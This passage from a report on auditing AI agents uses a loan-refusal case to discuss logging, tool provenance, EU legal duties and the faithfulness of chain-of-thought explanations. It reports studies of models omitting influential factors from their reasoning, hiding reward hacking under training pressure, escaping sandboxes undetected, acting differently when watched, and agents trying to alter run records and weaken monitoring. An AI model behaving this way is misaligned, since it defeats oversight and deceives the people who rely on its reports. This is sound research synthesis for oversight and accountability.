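*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes responsibility for an agent's action as a chain that runs from the user through the agent, a skill and a tool to an outside service. In its example, agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party skill that calls an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log records B's call to the service, but not that A started the task or that the skill was selected at runtime.

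The loan case could have a similar chain. An employee asks the lender's agent to assess the application. The agent loads a skill for checking affordability, written by a consultancy, and calls the income tool as the skill directs. The income company then queries a payroll service. The payroll service logs the income company as the caller, and the income company logs the lender. The lender's log includes the agent but may omit the skill. Each log is correct, because a program normally records whoever contacted it directly, but nobody has a record of the whole chain. If the payroll service supplied a wrong figure, the applicant will complain to the lender, which has no record that the payroll service was involved.

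Credentials can make the logs misleading as well as incomplete. Some tool servers reuse their caller's access token to call the next service. That service's log then records the action under the token's original holder and omits the tool server. Kraishan's scan flagged this practice in 98 servers, about 0.7% of those scanned, and the estimate falls to 0.5% after correcting for false alarms.

It is unknown how many agent projects could reconstruct a full chain. Nian and colleagues offer indirect evidence from Agent Audit, a program that searches an agent's source code for security problems without running it. The program reported 617 findings in six prominent open-source projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) and classified 269 as critical. Tool misuse accounted for 64% of the findings, mostly functions that accept input from the model without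 checking it.

Nian and colleagues state that these security measurements do not directly measure auditability. They argue that a system that fails basic security checks is still unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. For example, nobody can assign responsibility between agents that do not authenticate each other. The connection is plausible but loose, because a project could log every call in full while accepting unchecked input, or be secure and log nothing.

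The count is also uncertain, since only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. Kraishan manually checked 294 findings from a different scanner and found that only 56% were correct. Five of the six projects come from research papers from 2023 and 2024, so the scan is weak evidence about the agents that banks or hospitals use today.

### Pinning, hashing and signing

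An operator can pin a tool to one version so that it doesn't update automatically. Users who had pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would have avoided the hidden copies, but anyone who first installed 1.0.16 and pinned it would still have been affected. Pinning also delays security fixes, and Liu and colleagues found that old versions often stop working.

The operator cannot pin the version of the code on a remote server, because the supplier decides which code runs at that address. Kraishan suggests that the client record the server's host on first use, along with the hash of any installed package, and alert the user if either changes. In the *ProbeID* tests, even pinning the version did not guarantee that behaviour stayed the same.

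With little computation, the lender's program can hash each tool definition whenever it fetches the list, compare the hash with the previous one, and save the full text if they differ. Bharti recommends a similar approach for people who audit the registry, with a new check whenever a description's hash changes and periodic checks of the whole catalogue. Rechecking the servers that change most often performed poorly. With enough capacity to recheck 5% of servers, it caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. An operator with a few dozen tools can check all of them. But a hash of the definition reveals only changes to the text, and the income company can change its calculation without changing the text.

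A digital signature goes further, because it lets a reader check who issued a text and whether anyone has altered it since. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signatures for MCP's messages and tool definitions, but it is an individual draft from August 2026, not an adopted standard. If the income company signed its replies, it could not easily deny having sent €2,140. The figure could still be wrong, though, and the author of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 like any other. The operator can separately sign its own log to protect the record after the call.

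### Registries and gateways

Registries could preserve some of the history that operators don't keep. Kraishan recommends that the MCP registry store each version of the tool definitions, publish the differences between versions, and require users to consent again when a server moves to a new host. An investigator could then look up the definition that applied on 3 March. This would help only with servers in the registry, which may not include a lender's private arrangement with an income company. It would also depend on suppliers submitting accurate definitions.

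A gateway is a program that sits between the agent and its tools and handles every call. The July version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes gateways easier to build because it requires web requests to carry the method and the tool's name in their headers. A gateway can then decide where a call may go without reading the body. To keep a useful record, it also has to save the arguments and the reply, which are in the body.

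Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a gateway that checks each tool call against the operator's rules and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. In the tests, it blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Its median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, whereas a model typically takes a second or more to respond. Delay is therefore a poor reason not to record calls, at least in a system of this kind.

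The gateway still captures only part of the chain. Its records identify the session and the program that made the call, but not everyone who passed the task along earlier. Other researchers have proposed signed tokens that identify whom an agent is acting for, but according to Nian and colleagues, these cover the moment of authorisation and not the rest of the run. A gateway also can't record any more of what happens inside a remote tool than the agent can observe. It would have recorded the call to postmark-mcp but not the hidden copy.

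### Access to the supplier's records

To find out how the income company calculated €2,140, the lender needs the company's cooperation, which is safest to secure before signing the contract. The contract could require the company to record, for every call, the request identifier, its code version, the payslips it used, the calculation method, and the version of any model that read the documents. It should also set a retention period, because a log that the company deletes after 30 days would be useless in September.

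A small lender may not have the bargaining power to get such terms. The supplier may refuse to reveal its methods, depend on a payroll service that shares nothing, or go out of business. Even with full access, the lender would rely on records that the supplier wrote and could have altered.

It would be simpler for the tool to return more information with each reply. Instead of "€2,140", the income company could return "€2,140, average of the payslips for December, January and February, calculation method 7". The lender would then have this information in its own log and not need to ask for it months later. If the September reply read "€2,310, latest payslip, February, calculation method 8", the lender would know that the company had changed its method and that the applicant's pay had not risen. The lender would still have to trust that the company had reported this information accurately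 in both replies.

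## Does the agent's own explanation show why it acted?

The lender may also have to decide how far to trust its own agent's account of the March decision. An employee could look up what the model wrote before it refused the loan, or ask the agent in September why it refused. Either would be quicker than recovering an old prompt or persuading the income company to open its records. But a fluent, plausible explanation can still be wrong, and the employee might not be able to tell from reading it.

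### Reasoning, summaries and later answers

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. In March the agent might have written, "Repayments are €770 and income is €2,140. That is 36.0%, above the 35% limit, so refuse." This text is part of the model's input when it produces the action, so it can affect the decision.

Some model providers send the operator a summary, such as "Compared repayments with the affordability limit", instead of the original text. If the original also mentioned the January note on seasonal workers, the lender couldn't tell that the summary had left it out.

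An answer to a later question is a different kind of evidence, because the model retains nothing from the March decision and generates an explanation to fit whatever the employee supplies. If the employee supplies only the application and the refusal, the agent uses prompt version 58, which sets a 40% limit. Repayments of 36.0% are below that limit, so the model would probably give a different reason, which might have nothing to do with the original decision.

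### What an operator can log

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, no display setting returns the raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes. On the newer models the summary is off by default, so the log has an empty field unless someone changed the setting before the run. The response includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the developer sends back on later calls so the model can continue from it.

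In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna reports searching Claude Code's session logs for the reasoning and finding only a 600-character signature. McCanna adds that access to the full text requires an enterprise agreement, so a large operator may want to ask about access before signing a contract.

OpenAI's documentation describes a similar arrangement, in which the company doesn't expose raw reasoning and returns summaries only to developers who opt in. If a developer chooses not to have OpenAI store responses, the company returns the reasoning encrypted. Operators using models from Google or another provider need to check whether they can get the raw text and whether summaries are on by default.

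Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the raw reasoning of the company's open-weight models, so an operator that hosts one can log all of it. The guide also tells developers to drop earlier reasoning from the prompt once the model has given a final answer. A complete log of the reasoning therefore doesn't show which parts were still in the prompt at a later step.

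| Explanation | When the model writes it | What the operator can log from Anthropic's or OpenAI's hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | Before the action | An encrypted copy that the operator can't read |
| Provider's summary | Alongside the response, usually with a second model | The text, if somebody turned summaries on before the run |
| Answer to a later question | Days or months afterwards | The text, which comes from a new run |

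The encrypted copy is of limited use months later. Only the Claude model that produced it and certain related models can read it. According to Anthropic's help page, a request from an affected customer will fail if the customer has changed the prompt, tools or messages that came before the reasoning. The customer can still send it without the reasoning. OpenAI removes reasoning when a developer switches to another model family and, from GPT-6.2, when a developer edits earlier content. A field in the response gives the reason for the removal. Operators should log this field, because it shows that the model continued without some of its earlier reasoning.

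The number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI reports for each response, is also worth logging. A refusal after 40 reasoning tokens and one after 9,000 probably came about differently, although the count doesn't show why either happened. The operator can also require the agent to include a short statement of its reasons in the answer and keep that statement in full, but this doesn't make the statement any more faithful to the agent's actual reasons.

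### How researchers test whether an explanation is faithful

The usual test changes one thing in the input and looks for it in the explanation. In the loan case it could go like this:

1. Run the agent many times on the same application and record the decisions.
2. Add a remark that should not matter, such as "A colleague expects this one to be refused", and run it as many times again.
3. Compare the refusal rates. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the remark affected the decision.
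4. Read the explanations for the additional refusals, and count how many give the remark as a reason.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the correct answer was always option (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it. Biases of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

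Those models reasoned in writing because they were prompted to. Developers have since trained models to reason at length by default. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it switched to the hinted answer, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%.

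Some models would have switched anyway, because their answers vary from run to run, so the study corrects for chance. Let n be the number of options, p the probability of switching from another answer to the hinted one, and q the probability of switching between two answers that the hint did not suggest. If random switches are spread evenly over the options, the share of switches to the hinted answer that the hint caused is

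α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p).

For example, with four options, p = 30% and q = 10%, random switching accounts for 5 of the 30 percentage points, and α is 0.83. If 20% of the explanations mention the hint, the corrected rate is 20% / 0.83 = 24%. The uncorrected rate would make the models look somewhat less faithful than they are.

The explanations that left out the hint were also longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they averaged 2,064 tokens, compared with 1,439 for those that mentioned it. A long, careful-looking explanation may therefore still leave out the factor that mattered.

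These tests measure how often a model's explanation omits a factor that a researcher planted, usually in an exam question. They cannot show whether the explanation of one particular loan refusal is faithful. Both studies also used models that are now old.

### Why written reasoning can still be informative

There is still a good case for reading an agent's written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, calls this reasoning a unique opportunity for safety, but one that is imperfect and possibly fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that reading the reasoning can be far more effective at detecting misbehaviour than watching only actions and outputs.

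*Monitoring Monitorability* supports this with a broad set of tests. Some change the input, as in the hint studies, while others check whether a reader can work out from the reasoning how the model reached its answer or whether the answer has a certain property. The paper found that monitors that could read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions, and that current models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. Longer reasoning was typically more informative. This result is about what happens when models do more of their thinking in writing, so it does not necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues, who compared faithful and unfaithful explanations of similar questions.

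The main argument for trusting a model's written reasoning is that the model sometimes needs it. If a model can't solve a problem without intermediate steps, the steps it writes are likely to be part of how it solved the problem. In the same way, most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, and the paper shows their actual working. A person who multiplies 6 by 7 mentally can give any account of how they did it. Using a hint like "the answer is C" also requires no written working, which may be why models so often leave the hint out of their reasoning.

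This argument is weakest in the case where the lender would most like to rely on it. A current model can surely compare 36.0% with 35% without writing anything down, so its written reasoning about the refusal could be an afterthought. If the agent had to reconcile two years of bank statements with irregular income from four employers, its written reasoning would probably be better evidence of why it acted.

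### What the 2026 results changed

The strength of the argument from necessity depends on how much models can do without writing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks this as part of monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

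凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that any earlier model in the tests had solved this way would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and lending decisions differ from mathematics problems, but many routine decisions about customers are presumably easier than a 40-minute competition problem.

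Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although this was still hard for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models leave content out in ordinary use without being told to.

A further test examined what an observer can learn from actions alone. The researchers told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of rounds, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all rounds. The monitor caught almost all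 the cases that required the most complex actions. These results are a reason to keep any available reasoning in an agent's records, since a list of tool calls may not show what the agent was trying to do.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes using two measures: a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning and its ability to control what the reasoning contains. The first improves as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 8 means that it is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is one of developers' main aims, so better models tend to need written reasoning less. Some changes to the architecture have the same effect. OpenAI describes both measures as imperfect, but concludes that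 models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and argues that every leading developer should publish the relationship for its own models.

In March 2026, OpenAI presented models' poor control over their reasoning as good news, and found that control decreased with further training and with longer reasoning. But by November, it had found that control can increase with both reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, and training on text written by other models. The difficulty that AISI saw in very long reasoning still fits the March result. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro already had stronger control than any current model when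 it came out, but nobody knew because the benchmark did not exist yet. An operator that relied on that model's reasoning at the time could not have taken this into account.

A model may behave differently when it believes somebody is watching, which also complicates the tests. In 96% of the rounds of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. An explanation from a test may therefore differ from the one the same agent would write while handling a real application.

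### How training can change what a model writes

Google analysed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. It looked for reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. The reasoning became less informative while reward hacking became more common.

Cheng quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Somebody who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was going away. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

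In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. But this was a small run that did not produce a released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded reasoning while training its own models, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research mostly accepts this conclusion in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. An operator can't tell from a model's reasoning whether its provider made this kind of mistake.

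Training may also make an agent's reasoning a better guide to its decisions. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose rewarding reasoning for its mutual information with the output, meaning how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. If an agent refuses half of all applications, a reader begins with one bit of uncertainty about each decision. If the reasoning lets the reader predict each decision with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied 0.53 bits. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and in models they had not altered this way.

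Reasoning can be highly predictive of what a model will do without giving the cause, so it may not help the loan applicant. For example, "This applicant looks unreliable, so refuse" predicts the refusal perfectly, but it omits the income figure and the limit.

### What weight a reviewer can give it

With an agent that uses tools, a reviewer can check part of the explanation against the log. Suppose the March reasoning contained these statements:

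| Statement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| "The tool returned €2,140" | Compare it with the logged reply |
| "I checked the income twice" | Count the logged calls |
| "Repayments are 36.0% of income" | Divide €770 by €2,140 |
| "I refused because of the 35% limit" | Rerun the case without the limit |
| "The January note made no difference" | Rerun the case without the note |

A reviewer can check the agent's statements about calls, results and arithmetic using the log alone, and if one of these is false, the reviewer has good reason to doubt the rest. To check statements about causes, the reviewer needs to rerun the agent.

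Real incidents suggest that the reasoning is still worth reading. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the company's monitoring, and according to 凤凰网, their reasoning remained transparent. The evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that an agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. However, these are only the cases that somebody detected, so they may overstate how often an agent's reasoning reveals such behaviour.

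Mentioning a factor is much stronger evidence that it mattered than omitting it is evidence that it didn't. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the applicant's remark about a recent move influenced the refusal. Suppose also that the model mentions an influential factor 25% of the time, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the hint tests, and wrongly cites an irrelevant one 1% of the time, which is only a guess. If the reasoning cites the move, the probability that it mattered rises to 96%. If the reasoning doesn't mention the move, the probability falls only to 43%. Even if the model mentioned influential factors 90% of the time, the probability after an omission would still be 9%.

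The same calculation gives a weaker result for the 35% limit. The limit is the obvious reason to give, so a model would probably cite it in almost any refusal, whether or not it was decisive. An unexpected or embarrassing reason is therefore better evidence of why the model acted than one that repeats the lender's policy.

Raw reasoning deserves the most weight, particularly when the task was too hard to do without it. A provider's summary deserves less, because another model wrote it and left things out. An answer written months later is best treated as a hypothesis. The reviewer can test it by rerunning the case or by examining the model's internals, if they are accessible. The lender would be safer taking the reason in its refusal letter from the logged figures and a rerun than copying the agent's own paragraph, whatever the law requires the letter to contain.

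## What does European law require to be recorded and explained?

Two European laws are relevant to the lender's refusal letter. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people rights over the use of their personal data, including a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems much as older laws regulate machinery, and it imposes its main logging and oversight duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of those duties.

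Under the AI Act, a "provider" is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider need not be the company that trained the model. A "deployer", called the operator in this report, is the organisation that uses the system. A lender that builds its own credit agent from a hosted model, a prompt and a few tools is probably both. If the lender buys a finished credit agent, the seller is the provider and the lender is only the deployer.

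### When an agent counts as high-risk

The AI Act has no separate rules for agents. In an FAQ quoted in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Commission says an agent is an AI system under the Act because it contains at least a general-purpose model and usually has an interface. Whether it is high-risk depends mostly on its intended purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore advises companies that sell agents to consider what customers will use them for and what other uses are reasonably foreseeable.

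An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education. The lender's agent falls under point 5(b) of that annex, which lists systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting fraud.

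*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that the high-risk class is narrower than people often assume. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and profiling includes automatically evaluating somebody's economic situation. An agent that compares an applicant's income with the repayments is almost certainly profiling, so it would be high-risk even if an employee signed every refusal.

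### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026.

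If the lender's agent is in service before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly after that date. Systems already in service by then that are intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly.

The amendment changed the dates but did not reword Articles 12, 13, 14, 19, 26 and 86 or the definition of a substantial modification. It reworded only one of the provisions that matter most for tracing an agent's decision, Article 25, which divides duties along the supply chain.

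### What the logs must cover, and who keeps them

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, part of an online edition of the Act, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider to monitor the system after it goes on the market;
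- helping the deployer to monitor its operation.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for credit systems, and it does not expressly require the lender's agent to log the assembled prompt, the tool's description or the reply of €2,140.

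The general standard is traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". For a system that decides who gets a loan, a log that omits the applicant's income and the limit would be hard to defend. But this is an interpretation, and all three purposes concern how the system behaves over time, not how it decided one person's case. A log of error counts and version changes could plausibly serve them without explaining the March refusal.

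Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and *Article 26* puts a similar duty on deployers. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law says otherwise. If a credit application is refused on 3 March, the minimum period ends on 3 September, so the logs may be gone if the applicant writes a week later. A longer period would suit credit decisions better, although data protection law limits how long a company may keep personal data. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law.

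The duties to keep logs under Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under the organisation's control. The lender controls its copy of the tool's reply, but not the payslip calculation on the income company's server or the readable form of the model's reasoning. The income company is neither provider nor deployer of the credit agent, so neither article requires it to keep any record of the call.

### Information for operators and human oversight

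Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act. The provider's instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations. They must also describe any changes the provider planned in advance and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. They need to cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so the article may permit a system that can explain very little.

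Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* notes that companies often present an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording the reviewer's name and authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

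In the loan case, an employee who sees only "Refuse: affordability" cannot exercise much oversight. The employee would need to see the tool's original reply to notice that a payslip was missing. An investigator would later need to know whether the screen had shown that reply.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in reaching the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions based on the output of almost any Annex III system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person has to request the explanation, but the deployer must tell people without being asked that a high-risk system is making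 or assisting decisions about them.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right. An opinion article published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. It probably adds most where an employee makes the final decision using an agent's recommendation, because the GDPR right concerns automated decisions. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. Article 86 does not say this explicitly, but an explanation would hardly be meaningful if nobody could use it to find a mistake.

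It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual from Austria's Sozialministerium, gave the date as 2 August 2026. The amendment delayed only three sections of a different chapter, so it did not expressly postpone Article 86. However, one of those sections contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and the exemption for systems already in use refers to the Act as a whole. The better reading seems to be that someone refused a loan in 2026 cannot yet rely on Article 86.

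### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

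A decision may still fall under these rules even if a person signs off on it. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that an automated credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The score in that case came from a separate company, but the ruling suggests that Article 22 may also apply to a lender whose staff approve nearly every recommendation from an agent.

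In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the EU explained what "meaningful information" requires. According to the press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The customer wanted to know how the assessment was made.

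According to a passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the customer may demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because an ordinary person could not use either. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

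The lender may need a trace to write the short explanation that the Court requires, but sending the applicant the complete trace, with its long prompt, tool definitions and calls, would not satisfy the Court. The explanation must also describe the principles "actually" applied, and one based on September's prompt would describe principles that the agent did not apply in March.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, but the Court held that a company cannot decide such a claim itself. National law also cannot impose a general ban on access to trade secrets. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that the company must disclose the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The lender could use this procedure for its own scoring rules, but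 it cannot submit the income company's method if it has never had it.

### What the lender would have to produce in September

Suppose the agent refused the loan without human involvement and the applicant requests an explanation in September. A good answer could be short:

"Your repayments would have been €770 a month, which is 36.0% of the €2,140 monthly income that the income company reported to us. Our limit was 35%. With a monthly income of €2,200, you would have met it."

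The last sentence follows the Court's suggestion, since €770 is 35% of €2,200. It also lets an applicant who earned €2,310 in March see that the income figure was the problem and dispute it. The lender needs the facts below to write these sentences truthfully.

| Fact | Why the law makes it relevant | If the lender kept only the refusal letter |
|---|---|---|
| An agent took the decision, and no employee reviewed it | It determines whether GDPR Article 22 applies, and Article 86 covers the AI system's role | Missing, unless the letter mentions it |
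| The income figure of €2,140 | It is personal data used in the decision | Missing, and the tool now returns €2,310 |
| The income company as the source | GDPR Article 15 covers the source of data that the person did not supply | Perhaps recoverable from the contract |
| The 35% limit and the calculation | They are the principles "actually applied" | Missing, and the current prompt contains 40% |
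| The income that would have met the limit | It is one way to make the logic intelligible | Impossible to calculate without the March limit |
| How the income company reached €2,140 | The applicant may need it to contest the figure | Missing, and probably missing from a full log too |

The reason given in the letter, that repayments were too high relative to income, is true but too general, and an employee could not get the missing details from the current system.

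Explaining the decision is harder if the prompt set no percentage, because even a full trace might not show which fact decided the result. The GDPR does not excuse a company because its system is complicated. The lender would have to test how the result changes when the facts are varied, or choose a system whose decisions it can explain.

The AI Act would also apply if an agent that entered service in January 2028 refused an application that March. The lender would have to keep the logs for at least six months, and keeping only the letter would normally breach that duty.

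### Is a new prompt or tool a substantial modification?

Before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market or into service, it must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in that assessment and either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a system modified in this way is legally a new system and needs a new assessment. For credit systems, the provider does the assessment itself, which still takes work, though less than an assessment involving an outside body.

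The loan agent's prompt went from version 41 to version 58 between March and September. A new assessment for each of those 17 changes would be impractical, and the definition doesn't seem to require it. It could apply to typical changes like this:

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Someone corrects a typing error | Not substantial, if behaviour stays the same |
| The limit rises from 35% to 40%, and the assessment covered limits from 30% to 45% | Not substantial, because the provider planned it |
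| A general instruction about struggling to repay replaces the limit | Probably substantial if unplanned, because it may reduce accuracy and make the output harder to interpret |
| The agent gets a new tool that searches applicants' social media | Probably substantial if unplanned, because it introduces new kinds of error and bias |
| The lender starts using the agent to price life insurance | Substantial if unplanned, because the purpose is new |
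| The income company switches from average pay to the latest payslip | Unclear, and the lender may not know about it |

The definition depends on a change's effect rather than the number of words altered, which fits the results of the skill experiments. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that companies might still argue that changing a prompt doesn't modify the system. This argument looks weak, because the definition refers to changes to the AI system, and the prompt is part of that system.

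*Update Opacity* (2026) notes that changes affecting transparency or human oversight can also matter for conformity. A new prompt could therefore be a substantial modification if, for example, it stopped the agent from showing the employee its calculation, even if the agent's decisions remained just as accurate.

The practical solution is to plan changes in advance. A provider could specify a range for the limit, a list of approved tools and a set of tests that each new prompt must pass. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions that companies would still have to answer, including how they distinguish configuration changes from substantial ones, which tests must pass after a change, and how the logs record the results. It is also unclear how broad the plan may be, though a plan that says only "staff may edit the prompt" would presumably not count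 as foreseeing every possible edit.

An agent's memory also makes the Act's rule on substantial modifications harder to apply. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. An agent that writes notes to itself arguably continues to learn, although its model's weights stay the same. But the provider can hardly determine in advance what the agent will write in a note about, for example, seasonal workers.

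### How duties divide among the companies

The European Commission's *Article 25* sets out when someone other than the original provider takes on the provider's duties. A lender takes them on if it buys a credit agent and substantially modifies it, or if it buys a general office agent that is not high-risk and uses it to assess credit. An edit to the prompt can therefore change who is responsible for the system's logging, instructions and conformity assessment.

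The original provider must then help, and since the amendment this expressly includes providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. But a provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. The maker of a general office agent can therefore avoid the duty with a line in its terms, which would leave the lender with the provider's duties and little of the information it needs to fulfil them.

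The provider of the high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers of models and tools that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to AI models and made breaches punishable by fines. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* had reported both changes as part of a provisional deal. If the lender is the provider, it now has a legal basis for asking the income company to disclose its calculation method and keep records of each call.

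This basis has limits:

- The agreement is between the provider and the supplier, so a lender that merely uses a finished agent depends on what the agent's seller negotiated.
- The rule doesn't cover tools that their makers offer to the public under a free and open-source licence, which includes many MCP servers. General-purpose models don't benefit from this exception.
- It is uncertain whether the payroll service behind the income company counts as a supplier to the credit agent at all.

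The applicant can ask the lender for an explanation regardless of the contracts. Article 86 of the AI Act places the duty to explain on the deployer, and the GDPR places it on the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data.

### Standards and guidance

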